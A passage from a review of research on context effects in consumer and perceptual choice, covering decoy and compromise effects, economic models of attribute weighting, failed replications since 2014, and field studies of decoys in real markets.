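The attraction results moved in the predicted direction, although the evidence for a reversal was weak. The compromise effect shrank but did not reverse. Trueblood, Liu and colleagues attributed this to the positions of the options on the screen, based on an unplanned analysis. They also had to make attention more sensitive to similarity to get a compromise effect when they simulated the experiment. These experiments had about 100 to 120 participants each, and a later version of *Attentional Dynamics Explain the Elusive Nature of Context Effects* raised the total to 887.

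Liu and Trueblood, in *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice*, tested the assumption that context effects occur because people work out their preferences as they choose. They paid online workers to choose among counting jobs that differed in length and difficulty, and then do the ones they chose. Context effects persisted after workers had learned what they liked, so unfamiliarity can't be the only cause. But the effects were the reverse of the usual ones, and were reversed again in a third experiment with consumer goods and gambles that people only read about.

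### Comparing whole options

Most of these models treat height and width as separate attributes, but people may judge a rectangle as a whole. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, pointed out that a decoy would then have a different effect. Suppose the target is 10 wide and 5 high, the competitor 5 wide and 10 high, and the decoy 10 wide and 4 high. Only the target is at least as good as the decoy on both attributes. But the target and competitor both have an area of 50, compared with the decoy's 40, so if people compare whole rectangles in pairs and give the larger one a point, the decoy gives neither an advantage over the other.

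Rath and colleagues designed star-like shapes that made it much easier to see that the target was larger than the decoy than to see that the competitor was. The difference was smaller with rectangles. When they arranged three shapes in a triangle, the stars produced an attraction effect and the rectangles produced none overall. This result supports models that count wins between pairs, provided that the comparisons depend on what people can see and not just on where the options lie on two scales.

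The compromise effect is harder to produce with win counts and rankings. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) presents a rule that scores options by their rank on each attribute. A decoy raises the target's rank on one attribute without raising the competitor's, so the rule produces an attraction effect. But the rule combines the scores in a weighted sum, so it can't put the middle option first.

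## Attribute weights as explicit functions of the choice set, since 2012

Economists wanted a formula, simpler than a model of deliberation, that calculates each attribute's weight from the options on offer. The simplified version of the 1993 model, w(C)·t(x), does not specify how the weights depend on the choice set C, and without a rule for this it can fit almost any choice shares among three options. Since 2012 economists have proposed several rules, and two of the best known make opposite assumptions.

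### Focusing and relative thinking

Both rules use an attribute's range, Δ, which is the difference between the best and worst scores on that attribute in the choice set. The scores are in units of utility, so a person without any bias would simply add them up. Kőszegi and Szeidl, in *A Model of Focusing in Economic Choice* (2013), proposed that people instead maximize

g(Δ₁)·t₁(x) + g(Δ₂)·t₂(x) + …

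where g rises with the range. The idea is that large differences attract attention. Someone deciding between California and the Midwest may think mostly about the climate, because the two places differ so much in that respect, and neglect many things that matter more to daily life. Kőszegi and Szeidl cite a 1998 study in which people in both regions wrongly predicted that Californians would be more satisfied with their lives. They also cite a study of college dorms, in which freshmen's predictions of how happy they would be depended heavily on location, which varied a lot between dorms, and not on social life, which varied little. Both studies concern predictions of happiness rather than choices.

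Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2019), in *A Model of Relative Thinking*, kept the formula but replaced g with a function w that falls as the range grows. A $5,000 difference in salary seems large among jobs that pay between $108,000 and $113,000, and small among jobs that pay between $68,000 and $153,000. They also assumed that w(Δ)·Δ rises with Δ, so that a difference spanning a wide range still counts for more in total than one spanning a narrow range. One function that meets both conditions is

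w(Δ) = (1 − ρ) + ρ/(Δ + ξ)

With ρ = 0.5 and ξ = 1, the weight is 0.667 for a range of 2 and 0.625 for a range of 3.

The options x = (4, 2) and y = (2, 4) have a range of 2 on each attribute, so the attributes have equal weights and the options tie under either rule. Adding the decoy (4, 1), which x dominates, leaves the first range at 2 but increases the second to 3. The table uses g(Δ) = Δ for focusing and the function above for relative thinking.

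| Rule | Weights | Value of x | Value of y | Value of the decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focusing | 2 and 3 | 14 | 16 | 11 |
| Relative thinking | 0.667 and 0.625 | 3.92 | 3.83 | 3.29 |

Focusing gives more weight to the second attribute, on which y is strong, so the decoy helps the competitor. Relative thinking gives that attribute less weight, so the decoy helps the target, as in the attraction effect. Kőszegi and Szeidl did not set out to explain decoys, and they leave clearly inferior options out of the choice set in their applications. If people dismiss the decoy before it can affect their focus, the focusing model predicts no effect.

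Relative thinking predicts more precisely where a decoy should lie. The decoy (3, 2) widens neither range, so it should have no effect. The decoy (4, 0) widens the second range to 4 and raises x's lead from 0.08 to 0.13. The 1982 results roughly fit the first prediction but not the second.

The model also limits the effect of a decoy. With these numbers, no inferior option, however bad, can make x beat (2, 5), because x's lead on the first attribute is worth at most 2 × 0.667 = 1.33, while its rival's lead on the second is worth at least 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

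The two rules can disagree even with only two options, if the options have more than two attributes. The options (2, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 5) have the same total. Under focusing, people prefer the second, because its single large advantage attracts attention. Under relative thinking, they prefer the first, because two moderate advantages together seem larger than one large one.

### Salience

In *Salience and Consumer Choice*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2012) let the weights differ between options in the same set. Their main example is a shopper who values a French wine at 30 and an Australian one at 20. The wines cost $20 and $10 in a shop, and $60 and $50 at a restaurant. In both places the French wine is worth 10 more and costs $10 more, so a shopper who weighs quality and price equally is indifferent. Bordalo and colleagues expect many people to buy the Australian wine in the shop and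 the French one at the restaurant.

In their model, an attribute is salient for an option if it stands out from the average in the set. If the option's level is a and the average is ā, a convenient measure is

σ(a, ā) = |a − ā| / (|a| + |ā|)

The model multiplies the weight of the attribute with the lower σ by δ, a number between 0 and 1, and then rescales both weights to sum to 1. If the weights start equal and δ = 0.5, the salient attribute, the one with the higher σ, gets two thirds of the weight and the other gets one third.

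In the shop, the French wine's quality is 30 and the average is 25, so σ is 5/55, or 0.09. Its price is $20 and the average is $15, so σ is 5/35, or 0.14. Price is therefore salient for the French wine, and it is also salient for the Australian wine. The French wine is worth 30/3 − 2 × 20/3 = −3.3, and the Australian wine is worth 0. At the restaurant, the $10 difference is small relative to the prices, so quality is salient for both wines and the French wine is worth 3.3 more than the Australian.

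If the shop adds a third wine, as good as the French one but priced at $30, the average price rises to $20. The French wine also costs $20, so its price no longer stands out. Its quality now stands out instead, because it is still above the average of 26.7, and the wine's value rises to 13.3. The Australian wine still stands out for its low price and stays at 0, while the third wine, the decoy, is worth −10. Quality now has a weight of two thirds for the French wine but one third for the Australian, so no single list of weights w(C) describes the whole set.

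The added wine need not be dominated. One with a quality of 32 at $30 would have the same effect, and the French wine would then be the middle option. The model therefore produces a compromise effect, but only when the new wine is a bad deal that makes the French one look good by comparison.

Bordalo and colleagues also predict that if people already prefer the better, more expensive product because its quality is salient, adding a poor deal generally won't make them switch to the cheaper one. They note that this asymmetry fits a 1995 review by Timothy Heath and Subimal Chatterjee, in which decoys typically increased demand for high-quality products but rarely for low-quality ones.

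The average can also include prices that people remember, which lets the model cover background context. In an experiment by Richard Thaler, people who imagined being on a beach said they would pay more for a beer from a resort hotel than for one from a grocery store, although they would drink it on the beach in both cases. In the model, someone with δ = 0.5 who values a beer at $4 would pay up to $3 when thinking of a $3 store price and up to $6 when thinking of a $6 resort price. The remembered price sets the amount only between $2 and $8.

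### Pairwise normalization

Landry and Webb (2019), in *Pairwise Normalization*, took their formula from neuroscience. A nerve cell can respond only within limits, so the brain cannot represent every quantity on one absolute scale. Experiments suggest that it represents a quantity relative to others, and the simplest form of this is a/(a + b), where b is the quantity that a is compared with. Landry and Webb applied the fraction to each attribute and each rival, and added up the results:

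V(x) = sum, over all rivals y and all attributes n, of xₙ/(xₙ + yₙ)

This resembles the comparison term of the 1993 model, but it uses the attribute scores themselves rather than the amounts by which one option leads another. The basic version has no parameters to estimate.

When the options are x = (4, 2) and y = (2, 4), each scores 4/6 + 2/6 = 1. Adding the decoy (4, 1) gives x another 4/8 + 2/3 = 1.167 and y another 2/6 + 4/5 = 1.133, so x leads by 0.03. With the decoy (4, 0) instead, the lead grows to 0.17. With (3, 2), x still leads, but by less than 0.01, whereas relative thinking predicts no lead.

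For two options with two attributes, the formula favors the one with the larger product of scores. This rewards balance. For example, the option (3, 3), with a product of 9, beats both x and y, whose products are 8. Taken literally, the formula also implies that (1, 1) beats (100, 0), which is hard to believe. Landry and Webb offer an extension with one parameter that avoids this.

The same formula explains why $5 off a cheap calculator seems worth more than $5 off an expensive one, because adding the same amount to both prices brings the fractions closer together. Relative thinking can explain this too, but only if people consider the calculator separately from the jacket and treat buying nothing as an option, so that the range of spending runs from zero to the calculator's price.

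### Limited attention to attributes

A different approach fixes the attention each attribute receives and lets the options' ranks change with the choice set. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (October 2026) presents two rules in which each attribute a has an attention probability γ(a) and people may choose nothing.

Under the additive rule, three options score 3, 2 and 1 on each attribute, from best to worst, and two options score 2 and 1. An option's choice probability is its score on each attribute times the attention to that attribute, averaged over the attributes and divided by the sum of the scores (6 for three options, 3 for two). Suppose that x is best on the first attribute, which has attention 0.6, and y is best on the second, which has attention 0.9. Option x dominates the decoy, which beats y on the first attribute.

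| Options on offer | x | y | Decoy | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 35% | 40% | – | 25% |
| x, y and the decoy | 30% | 27.5% | 17.5% | 25% |

The decoy moves x from second place to first. This happens whenever the first attribute gets less attention than the second but more than half as much.

However, the effect is weaker than in the 1982 experiments. The total share of x falls from 35% to 30%, and under this rule a target's total share can never rise when a decoy joins a pair. This is because an option in a pair gets two thirds of an attribute's attention if it ranks first and one third if it ranks second. With the decoy added, it gets at most a half if it ranked first in the pair and at most a third if it ranked second. The decoy also takes 23% of purchases, compared with 2% of choices in 1982.

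The additive rule can't rank a middle option first, because that option beats one end option only when the second attribute gets more attention, and beats the other only when the first does.

The multiplicative rule gives an option full credit only for the attributes on which it ranks first, and multiplies the results across attributes. It obeys regularity as long as the attributes stay the same, so it produces an attraction effect only if the decoy also changes which attributes people consider. It cannot explain the compromise effect, because a middle option never ranks first on any attribute. Its strength is explaining why people faced with many attributes often buy nothing.

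### Which models produce which effects

The quality of the added option partly determines whether a model produces a compromise effect. Adding (5, 1) to x = (4, 2) and y = (2, 4) makes x the middle option. All three options have a total of 6, and both attributes' ranges grow from 2 to 3, so focusing and relative thinking leave them tied. If the added option is (5, 0) instead, the second attribute's range grows more than the first's, and relative thinking ranks x above y.

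Pairwise normalization has the same limitation, except that it ranks options by the product of their attribute values. Adding (8, 1), whose product is 8, leaves a three-way tie, while adding (5, 1), whose product is 5, puts x ahead. Bushong and colleagues say that relative thinking misses some forms of the compromise effect, while Landry and Webb say that it produces one. These claims are compatible because the first concerns three equally good options, while the second concerns adding an inferior option.

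| Model | Attraction effect | Compromise effect |
|---|---|---|
| Focusing | No, a decoy that widens the target's weak attribute helps the competitor | No |
| Relative thinking | Yes, if the decoy widens the range of the target's weak attribute more than that of its strong one | Only if the added end option is inferior |
| Salience | In some sets, mainly for high-quality products | In some sets |
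| Pairwise normalization | Yes | Only if the added end option is inferior |
| Additive attention rule | Yes, in relative share | No |

Salience depends on both the decoy and the kind of attributes. In the wine example, the trade-off is between quality and price. When both attributes are desirable, as with options x and y, adding (4, 1) raises the value of each option from 2.7 to 3.3, so they remain tied.

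### The dispute over range

In 1982, Huber, Payne and Puto considered, among other explanations, the idea that a wide range reduces an attribute's weight. The early evidence went against it. According to Bushong and colleagues, Huber and Puto argued in 1983 that the size of the range made little difference to how often people switched, and Wedell found something similar in 1991. Simonson and Tversky treated the question as settled. But Heath and Chatterjee found in a 1995 meta-analysis that decoys had stronger effects when they lay further from the other options.

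Soltani, Benedetto De Martino and Colin Camerer reached the same conclusion in 2012, in their experiment in which one of three gambles disappeared before people chose. They had matched two of the gambles, which differed in chance of winning and prize size, so that each participant was indifferent between them. When Landry and Webb plotted the data, an inferior third gamble generally shifted choices toward whichever of the two was nearer to it, and the shift appeared to weaken as the third gamble improved.

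Experiments that move a decoy have a basic weakness, because adding or moving one option changes both the average and the range of an attribute. It also changes the decoy's similarity to the target, which matters in models such as decision field theory. A decoy that widens the range may therefore strengthen one cause of the attraction effect while weakening another.

Bushong and colleagues designed an experiment that changed the ranges and kept the averages constant. They recruited 570 people online, had them count symbols in five grids, and then asked them to rank four offers of further work. Two offers were the same for everyone: $2.20 for 14 grids and $2.80 for 18 grids. The other two were an obviously good offer and an obviously bad one, which widened either the range of pay or the range of work:

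- With a wide range of work, the other offers were $2.80 for 2 grids and $2.20 for 30 grids.
- With a wide range of pay, they were $4.50 for 14 grids and $0.50 for 18 grids.

To give people a reason to answer honestly, the researchers drew two of the four offers at random and gave each person the one they had ranked higher. When the amount of work varied widely, 46% ranked the $2.80 offer above the $2.20 offer, compared with 36% when pay varied widely. The difference was significant and in the direction that relative thinking predicts. Four extra grids seemed to matter less when another offer required 30.

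A hypothetical question gave a similar result. People imagined buying a phone for $500 after 30 minutes in a store, and said whether they would spend another 15 minutes on a survey to save $5. Of those who had expected a price between $490 and $510, 58% said yes. Of those who had expected a price between $190 and $810, 44% did. (The expected range of time varied in the opposite direction.)

In *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, Somerville (2022) tested the two theories by letting participants buy a cheap version of a product, a better but more expensive version, or nothing. Raising the price of the expensive version widens the range of prices. Under focusing, people should care more about price and buy less. Under relative thinking, the cheap version's price should seem smaller, so more people should buy it. In the supplement, Somerville works out the prices at which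 nobody should choose the expensive version, so that it acts purely as a decoy. The results favored relative thinking, since price increases that widened the range led to more purchases. Somerville estimates that adding a seemingly irrelevant option made the average participant willing to pay about 17% more.

These results show that a wider range can reduce an attribute's weight, but other evidence suggests that range isn't the whole explanation. In *A Test of Attribute Normalization via a Double Decoy Effect*, Daviet and Webb (2019) added a second decoy within the existing ranges. If only the ranges matter, this should not affect the target's share relative to the competitor's. On average that relative share fell significantly, though individuals varied a lot. Pairwise normalization allows for such a change because every new option adds comparisons. In the running example, adding (2, 3)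 to x, y and (4, 1) changes neither range but reduces the lead of x from 0.033 to 0.029. *Normalization of Consumer Valuations* also found that dividing by the values of the other options predicted choices in two experiments better than dividing by the range.

### When wide ranges attract attention

Focusing has its own experimental support, mostly from choices with more than two attributes. *Differences Attract* tested it with streams of payments, in which each payment date counts as an attribute. According to Bondi and coauthors, people chose a stream more often when added options widened the range of payments on the date when that stream paid more. The effect was weaker when people saw the payments as numbers rather than graphs, or had to wait before answering. In a 2022 experiment by Markus Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues, people agreed to too much overtime when it was spread over many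 days and the bonus came all at once.

Bushong and colleagues had suggested how focusing and relative thinking could both be right. People can attend to only a few attributes, so when there are many, they may concentrate on those with the widest ranges. Among the attributes they attend to, a wide range still makes a given difference look small. Relative thinking should then dominate when there are two attributes, and focusing should become more important as the number grows.

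In *Range Effects in Economic Choice*, Bondi, Csaba and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,603 people and a design much like that of the earlier counting experiment. The two fixed offers were £2.20 for 9 counting tasks and £2.70 for 12. Half of the participants saw only pay and counting, while the other half saw offers that also required them to translate numbers into letters and wait several minutes. In a later experiment, they returned to two attributes and added time pressure, with a possible bonus of 50 pence for ranking the offers within 30 seconds. The table shows how many people preferred the £2.20 offer, which required less counting.

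| Condition | Wide range of counting | Wide range of pay |
|---|---|---|
| Two attributes | 48.1% | 47.3% |
| Four attributes | 43.4% | 30.5% |
| Two attributes, time pressure | 59.1% | 49.6% |

Relative thinking predicts a higher number in the right-hand column, while focusing predicts a lower one. With four attributes, the number was 13 points lower, as focusing predicts, and this gap was significantly larger than the gap with two attributes. This supports half of the suggestion by Bushong and colleagues, but the other half was not supported because there was no range effect with two attributes. The two experiments differed in their exact offers, the difficulty of the counting and the recruitment website, and the difference between their results was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

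The time-pressure result is harder to reconcile with the suggestion, since focusing appeared with only two attributes. Bondi and colleagues think people in a hurry have time to consider only the attribute that stands out. If so, hurrying should also weaken the attraction effect, or even reverse it, because focusing favors the competitor. Pettibone found that hurrying did weaken the effect, but the models of deliberation predict that too.

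## Failed replications and the conditions for context effects, since 2014

In August 2014 the *Journal of Marketing Research* published two papers that cast doubt on how general the attraction effect is, along with replies from Simonson and from Huber, Payne and Puto. Most models of deliberation assume that the effect is established and that a good theory has to reproduce it.

### Numbers, pictures and tastes

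Nearly all the published evidence came from options described only by numbers, such as a television with a picture quality of 7.3 and a price of $390, but someone buying a television in a shop looks at the picture. Frederick and colleagues therefore ran 19 studies in which people could see, taste or recognize at least one attribute. Some people chose between cherry and grape Kool-Aid, with or without a diluted grape drink as the decoy, and others between an apple and an orange, with or without a moldy orange.

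None of the 19 studies produced a significant attraction effect. The diluted drink reduced the share of regular grape from 53% to 39%, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Frederick and colleagues call such a drop a repulsion effect. The only significant one occurred when a brand called Duck Fart Spring Water was added to a list of bottled waters, and the share of Volvic spring water fell from 70% to 52%.

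Across the 19 studies, the decoy got an average of 6% of choices, and the target's share fell by an average of 6 points. On average, the decoy's share came from the target and the competitor's share did not change, as would happen if everyone had a fixed ranking of the options.

These studies don't show that the lack of numbers was responsible, because the products also differed from those in earlier experiments. Frederick and colleagues therefore ran other studies that presented the same options in two formats. In one, people chose between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516, and the decoy was a 23% chance of $507. Some people read the probabilities as numbers, and others saw them as shaded areas on a wheel. A second experiment used smaller prizes. In a third, people learned about a television's picture quality from either a rating or a sample photo. The table gives the target's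 share without the decoy and then with it.

| Options | Numbers only | With a wheel or photo |
|---|---|---|
| Gambles for $197 or $516 | 14%, 28% | 24%, 26% |
| Gambles for $12 or $33 | 21%, 37% | 34%, 35% |
| Televisions at $503 or $350 | 33%, 57% | 53%, 35% |

All three increases with numbers were significant, and none of the changes with pictures was. But in the gamble experiments, the two formats gave almost the same choice shares once the decoy was on offer. Without the decoy, people chose the risky gamble more often when it was shown as a wheel than when it was described with numbers. The wheel may therefore have made that gamble more attractive by itself, rather than stopping the decoy from working.

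Across their 38 studies, Frederick and colleagues found a significant attraction effect in four of five tests that used only numbers, two of five that combined numbers with pictures or descriptions, and none of the 27 in which people could experience or judge an attribute without a number.

One of the four successes depends on a correction for random clicks. When 4,033 people answered the television question online, the target's share with numerical ratings was 29% without the decoy and 28% with it. The decoy got 16%, probably because many people clicked at random to get back to the web page they were reading. After correcting for this, Frederick and colleagues calculated that the decoy raised the target's share from 10% to 23%.

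*More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (Yang and Lynn, 2014) reported 91 tests with 23 kinds of product, of which only 11 produced a reliable effect. Four or five would be expected by chance at the usual 5% level, but significantly more than 11 would be expected if the effect were general. With pictures or meaningful verbal descriptions, the effect appeared no more often than expected by chance.

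### Repeating the earlier experiments

Frederick and colleagues knew of only five published studies that had found an attraction effect with less abstract options. They repeated all five and found no effect in any.

In the original 1992 pen experiment, adding an unattractive pen to the options raised the share of students who chose a Cross pen over $6 by 10 percentage points. The experiment was repeated with 518 picnickers in Boston, using a Bic as the unattractive pen. The Cross pen's share fell from 33% to 30% when the question was about trading the money for a pen, and from 38% to 32% when it was a simple choice between them. Pooling the two versions gives a drop of 4 points with a standard error of 4, so a true increase of 10 points is very unlikely for these people and pens. The conditions differed slightly, however, because some of the original students received what they had chosen,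 while the picnickers' choices were hypothetical.

The repeat of the towel experiment is less informative. Among 200 Yale students, the good towel got 24% of choices when students saw only the pair and 27% when they also saw a poor towel. Only 52 students saw the poor towel, so the standard error of the difference is almost 8 points, and the result can't rule out an effect as large as the 11-point gap found in 1992. The poor tissue didn't work as a decoy, because 21% of the students who saw it chose it.

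The price list for *The Economist* had become a favorite example, partly through Dan Ariely's 2008 book *Predictably Irrational*. Ariely reported that adding a print-only decoy raised the combined subscription's share from 32% to 84% in a class of business students. Among 256 picnickers who saw the same list, 26% chose the combined subscription without the decoy and 23% chose it with the decoy. Among 2,003 people online, the shares were 25% and 21%. Without the decoy, about three quarters of each group chose the cheaper web subscription, so most of them may have had a clear preference that a decoy couldn't change.

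The other two replications used verbal descriptions of restaurants and judgments of rectangles. The target restaurant's share rose from 47% to 49%, and the target rectangle's fell from 47% to 42%. The rectangle task had 40 judgments per person instead of the original 720, and the shapes varied more.

Frederick and colleagues did replicate an older experiment on frozen orange juice. In 1987, Srinivasan Ratneshwar, Allan Shocker and David Stewart had found a large attraction effect when people saw only prices and quality ratings. In the repeat of that condition, the target's share rose from 26% to 56%. It also rose, from 14% to 26%, when a verbal description accompanied each rating, although the 1987 experiment had found no effect there. The effect disappeared when Frederick and colleagues kept the descriptions but left out the ratings.

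### What the replies ask of a fair test

Simonson, in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, replied that a decoy is usually a minor influence on choice. It makes little difference if people care much more about the products' attributes or their own values, and it can't work unless people perceive that the target dominates the decoy. Simonson thought Frederick and colleagues should have studied what makes people perceive dominance and followed the original experiments more closely. He judged that most of Yang and Lynn's tests, as far as one could tell, were not proper tests of the effect.

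Lee (2014), writing for Stanford's business school, reports Simonson's explanation of the television results. People who look at sample pictures judge each one by itself and may pay too little attention to price to notice that one television dominates another.

Simonson also reported a new experiment with paper shredders. One shredder cost $56.95 and took 7 sheets at a time, and another cost $74.54 and took 10. The 10-sheet shredder's share rose from 21% to 36% when the choice also included a third shredder that cost more and took fewer sheets than the 10-sheet one. With 95 participants, these percentages match 10 of 48 people and 17 of 47. The difference is only 1.7 standard errors, so the experiment is weak evidence by itself.

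Huber, Payne and Puto stressed prior preferences in their reply. They expect a decoy to have little effect on someone who clearly prefers the target or the competitor, and more effect when preferences are weak, for example because the products are unfamiliar (quoted in Crosetto and Gaudeul, 2016).

A decoy can shift choices much more when people are nearly indifferent between the target and the competitor. In his 1989 experiments, Simonson estimated that being a decoy's target added 1.17 to an option's value in a logit model. If everyone is indifferent between the two options, that increase raises the target's share from 50% to 76%. If half of the people instead prefer apples by 4 units and the other half prefer oranges by 4 units, it raises the target's share from 50% to only 52.5%. An experiment would need more than 6,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that change.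 The lack of an effect with apples and oranges is therefore compatible with a decoy that adds as much value as in 1989.

The gambles are harder for the defenders to explain. In the experiment with smaller prizes, the decoy had the same chance of winning as the target and paid $30 instead of $33. The dominance was easy to see with a wheel too, and only one of 204 people chose the decoy. People were randomly assigned to see a wheel or numbers, so the two groups should also have had similar attitudes to risk. In another study, people first estimated the probabilities from the wheels, and the decoy still had no effect even though their average estimates were close to the true values.

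### Were the conditions known beforehand?

Researchers had published several of these conditions long before the failed replications, so defenders did not invent those conditions to explain the failures away. The 1987 orange juice study reported weaker effects when descriptions accompanied the ratings. In 1989, Simonson argued that a decoy breaks ties when weighing the attributes does not settle the choice. In 1992, Simonson and Tversky expected context to matter little to someone who habitually buys the same brand. Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993), in *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect*, studied seven influences on the effect, including existing brand preferences and the decoy's own share.

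The same literature also contains much broader claims. Mishra and colleagues called the effect "a real-world phenomenon, not just an experimental artifact", and others called it robust and practically significant. A reader of these claims in 2013 would have expected decoys to work on Kool-Aid and hotel rooms. The 2014 failures are good evidence against claims that broad, even if they don't refute the narrower version.

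Researchers can test the narrower version only if they check its conditions separately from the effect. If the only sign that people noticed the dominance is that the decoy worked, no result can count against the theory. Researchers can instead ask people which options are better than which others, or count how many choose the decoy. Measuring preferences takes more care, because an even split in a group may come from people who are indifferent or from two halves with strong opposite tastes. Crosetto and Gaudeul observed that experimenters had studied the effect only in people close to indifference. They measured its strength in money. Simonson's more general point, that other influences may outweigh a decoy, is difficult to test until someone specifies which influences and how strong they must be.

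Experiments on both asymmetric dominance and extremeness aversion have found context effects more often when the added option is close to the less popular of the original two. The successful numerical tests by Frederick and colleagues fit this pattern, since the gambles and televisions that gained share all started with a third of choices or less. But popularity doesn't explain the failures, because eight of the targets in their 19 more realistic studies started below 50%, and the relative share of those eight did not change on average.

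### Layout, order and format

Later experiments varied how the options appear on a screen, and Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) review several of them in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*. In 2019, Andrea Cataldo and Andrew Cohen showed attributes as bar graphs. They found the attraction effect when the layout made it easy to compare the options on one attribute at a time, but not when it grouped each option's attributes together.

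The order of the options also seemed to matter. Nathan Evans and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment with three rectangles in a row and found a strong attraction effect in three of the six possible orders. The effect reversed in two orders, both with the competitor between the target and the decoy. People may compare neighboring options more often, so the target's advantage over the decoy would be less noticeable when the two are separated.

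Mikhail Spektor, Sudeep Bhatia and Sebastian Gluth proposed in 2021 that the effect depends on how concretely the display represents the attributes, since a precise number makes dominance clearer than a vague impression. Hurrying also weakens the effect, and context changes people's choices more than it changes the prices they say they would pay.

Hasan and colleagues tested layout, order and format together in a registered report, which a journal accepts based on its plan before the researchers collect data. They recruited 2,293 people online and used six products, including paper towels, laptops and apartments. Most participants made 12 choices from sets of three, half presented with numbers and half with bar graphs. The three options appeared in all six possible orders, and decoys favored each option about equally often.

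The attraction effect was robust overall. For walking shoes, for example, the target's relative share was 62%. The strength of the effect depended on the order of the options and on whether people saw numbers or graphs. The layout made no difference, contrary to the 2019 result.

This is much stronger evidence for the effect than small classroom experiments provide, and it shows that the effect doesn't require written numbers. But a bar graph shows an exact amount on a scale, so people can see at once that one apartment is larger and better located than another. Photos of hotel rooms and the tastes of drinks are harder to compare. In a 2021 study that Hasan and colleagues cite, Trendl and colleagues found no attraction effect when people chose among movies by title.

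Results for shapes and other perceptual judgments remain mixed. *Perceptual Decoys Do Not Reliably Bias Choice* reports no reliable attraction effect among 50 people who each completed 400 trials of a task that had produced the effect in monkeys. But star-like shapes designed to make the target's advantage over the decoy obvious did produce the effect. This supports Simonson's condition that people must perceive dominance, though the gambles with wheels show that perceiving it may not be enough.

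### Total shares, relative shares and compromise

Researchers disagree partly about what counts as an attraction effect. Castillo points out that they use the name for two effects, only one of which violates regularity. Frederick and colleagues looked for the one that does. When the target's share rose, they counted decoy choices as choices of the competitor in their significance tests, so only a rise in the target's total share could count as an attraction effect. When the target's share fell, they counted decoy choices as choices of the target. Hasan and colleagues measured the target's share relative to the competitor's.

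The target's total share and relative share can move in opposite directions. In the hotel study by Frederick and colleagues, the target room's total share fell from 70% to 67%, but its relative share rose from 70% to 77% because 13% of people chose the decoy. In their 19 more realistic studies, however, the effect doesn't appear even when measured by relative share. The target's relative share rose in 7 studies and fell in 12, with an average drop of 3 points.

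Meta-analyses show the same contrast between the measures. *Where are the context effects?* combined 29,538 observations from 23 papers and found that the attraction, similarity and compromise effects all reliably change relative shares, but that the attraction and compromise effects only weakly affect total shares. In Heath and Chatterjee's 1995 meta-analysis, *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, decoys violated IIA throughout, but violated regularity only when they favored the higher-quality brand. The evidence against IIA is thus much stronger than the evidence against all random utility models.

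On these measures, the compromise effect has about the same record as the attraction effect. Lang judged these two the best supported context effects in experiments with realistic features, and the 2016 meta-analysis of extremeness aversion also supports the compromise effect. The compromise effect has not been disputed as the attraction effect was in 2014, because Frederick and colleagues and Yang and Lynn tested the attraction effect. Their failed replications therefore don't show whether people still favor the middle option when they judge products by sight or taste.

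Some apparent attraction effects may be compromise effects. The television and orange juice decoys were slightly cheaper than their targets and much worse in quality, so adding them also made the target the middle option. Frederick and colleagues acknowledged that this could partly or fully explain the orange juice result. A compromise effect doesn't explain the gamble results, because those decoys were no better than the target on either attribute.

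All these meta-analyses depend on what researchers chose to report. If journals prefer positive results, the averages will be too high, which makes the registered report by Hasan and colleagues especially useful.

### Decoys in actual markets

Field experiments have also given mixed results. Hoshino (2024) randomly encouraged creators on an online subscription service to add a decoy plan, and found that adding one raised sales. But Ismaël Rafai and colleagues (2022) found no evidence of an attraction effect among recommended flights in a large experiment on a flight-booking site.

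In *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect in 3.6 million wine purchases by about 755,000 customers of a British grocery chain. They took prices from the sales records and quality ratings from Vivino, a wine-rating website. Since the records didn't show what was on the shelves, they assumed wines sold in the same store on the same day had been available together. This gave them sets of 5 to 20 wines.

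They then picked 20 pairs of popular wines. In each pair, one wine was cheaper and the other had a higher rating, and customers bought the two about equally often. They used the average of the other wines in the set as the decoy.

When neither wine dominated this average, buyers divided evenly between the two. The cheaper wine's share of the pair's sales rose to about 52% when it dominated the average, and the better wine's share rose to about 51% when it did. These shifts are far smaller than most of those in classroom experiments, but Devine and colleagues estimate that a shift of 1% to 2% toward the more expensive wines could have added about £19,000 in revenue over the three months they studied.

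A shopper doesn't see an average wine, and a wine can beat the average on both price and quality without dominating any particular bottle. Devine and colleagues therefore also measured the proportion of the other wines that each target dominated, and found that the shift grew with that proportion. A more serious problem is that wines were not assigned to stores at random. Stores with different ranges may have different customers, and the statistical controls for the size, prices and ratings of each range may not remove all of those differences.

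The shift was much weaker among people who bought wine often. Huber, Payne and Puto's condition predicts this if frequent buyers already know which wines they like. Website ratings could also be a poor measure of what experienced buyers consider good wine, so the supposed decoys may not have looked inferior to them.

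## Estimating context effects from choice data, from 1985 to today

Theories such as relative thinking specify in advance how the options on offer change attribute weights. Other researchers try to estimate from data how the set of options affects the choice, without writing down functions like δ or w(Δ) by hand. They use a large number of choices, each recorded as a set of options and the one that a person picked. Marketing researchers were doing this by the 1980s, and computer scientists have since applied the idea to large datasets from surveys and websites.

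### Market shares and least squares

In *A New Class of Market Share Models*, Batsell and Polking (1985) wanted to replace Luce's rule because it doesn't account for some products competing more closely than others. Elimination by aspects does, but it has many parameters, and nobody had written software to estimate them. Software existed for models with correlated normal errors, but it couldn't guarantee the best fit.

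Batsell and Polking left aside how people choose and measured how products affect each other's shares. Their models use the logarithm of the ratio between two shares:

ln[P_C(x)/P_C(y)] = a_xy + (sum of b_xy(z) over the other products z in C) + …

Here a_xy is the log-odds when only x and y are on sale, and b_xy(z) is the change when z is added. Further terms cover combinations of added products. Under IIA, every term after a_xy is zero. If x and y sell equally well without z, but x outsells y by 3 to 2 when z is available, then b_xy(z) is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Since the right-hand side is a sum, ordinary least squares can estimate the terms. The researcher doesn't need to know which attributes matter, but can't use the estimates to predict sales of a product that nobody has offered yet.

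### Four models of compromise

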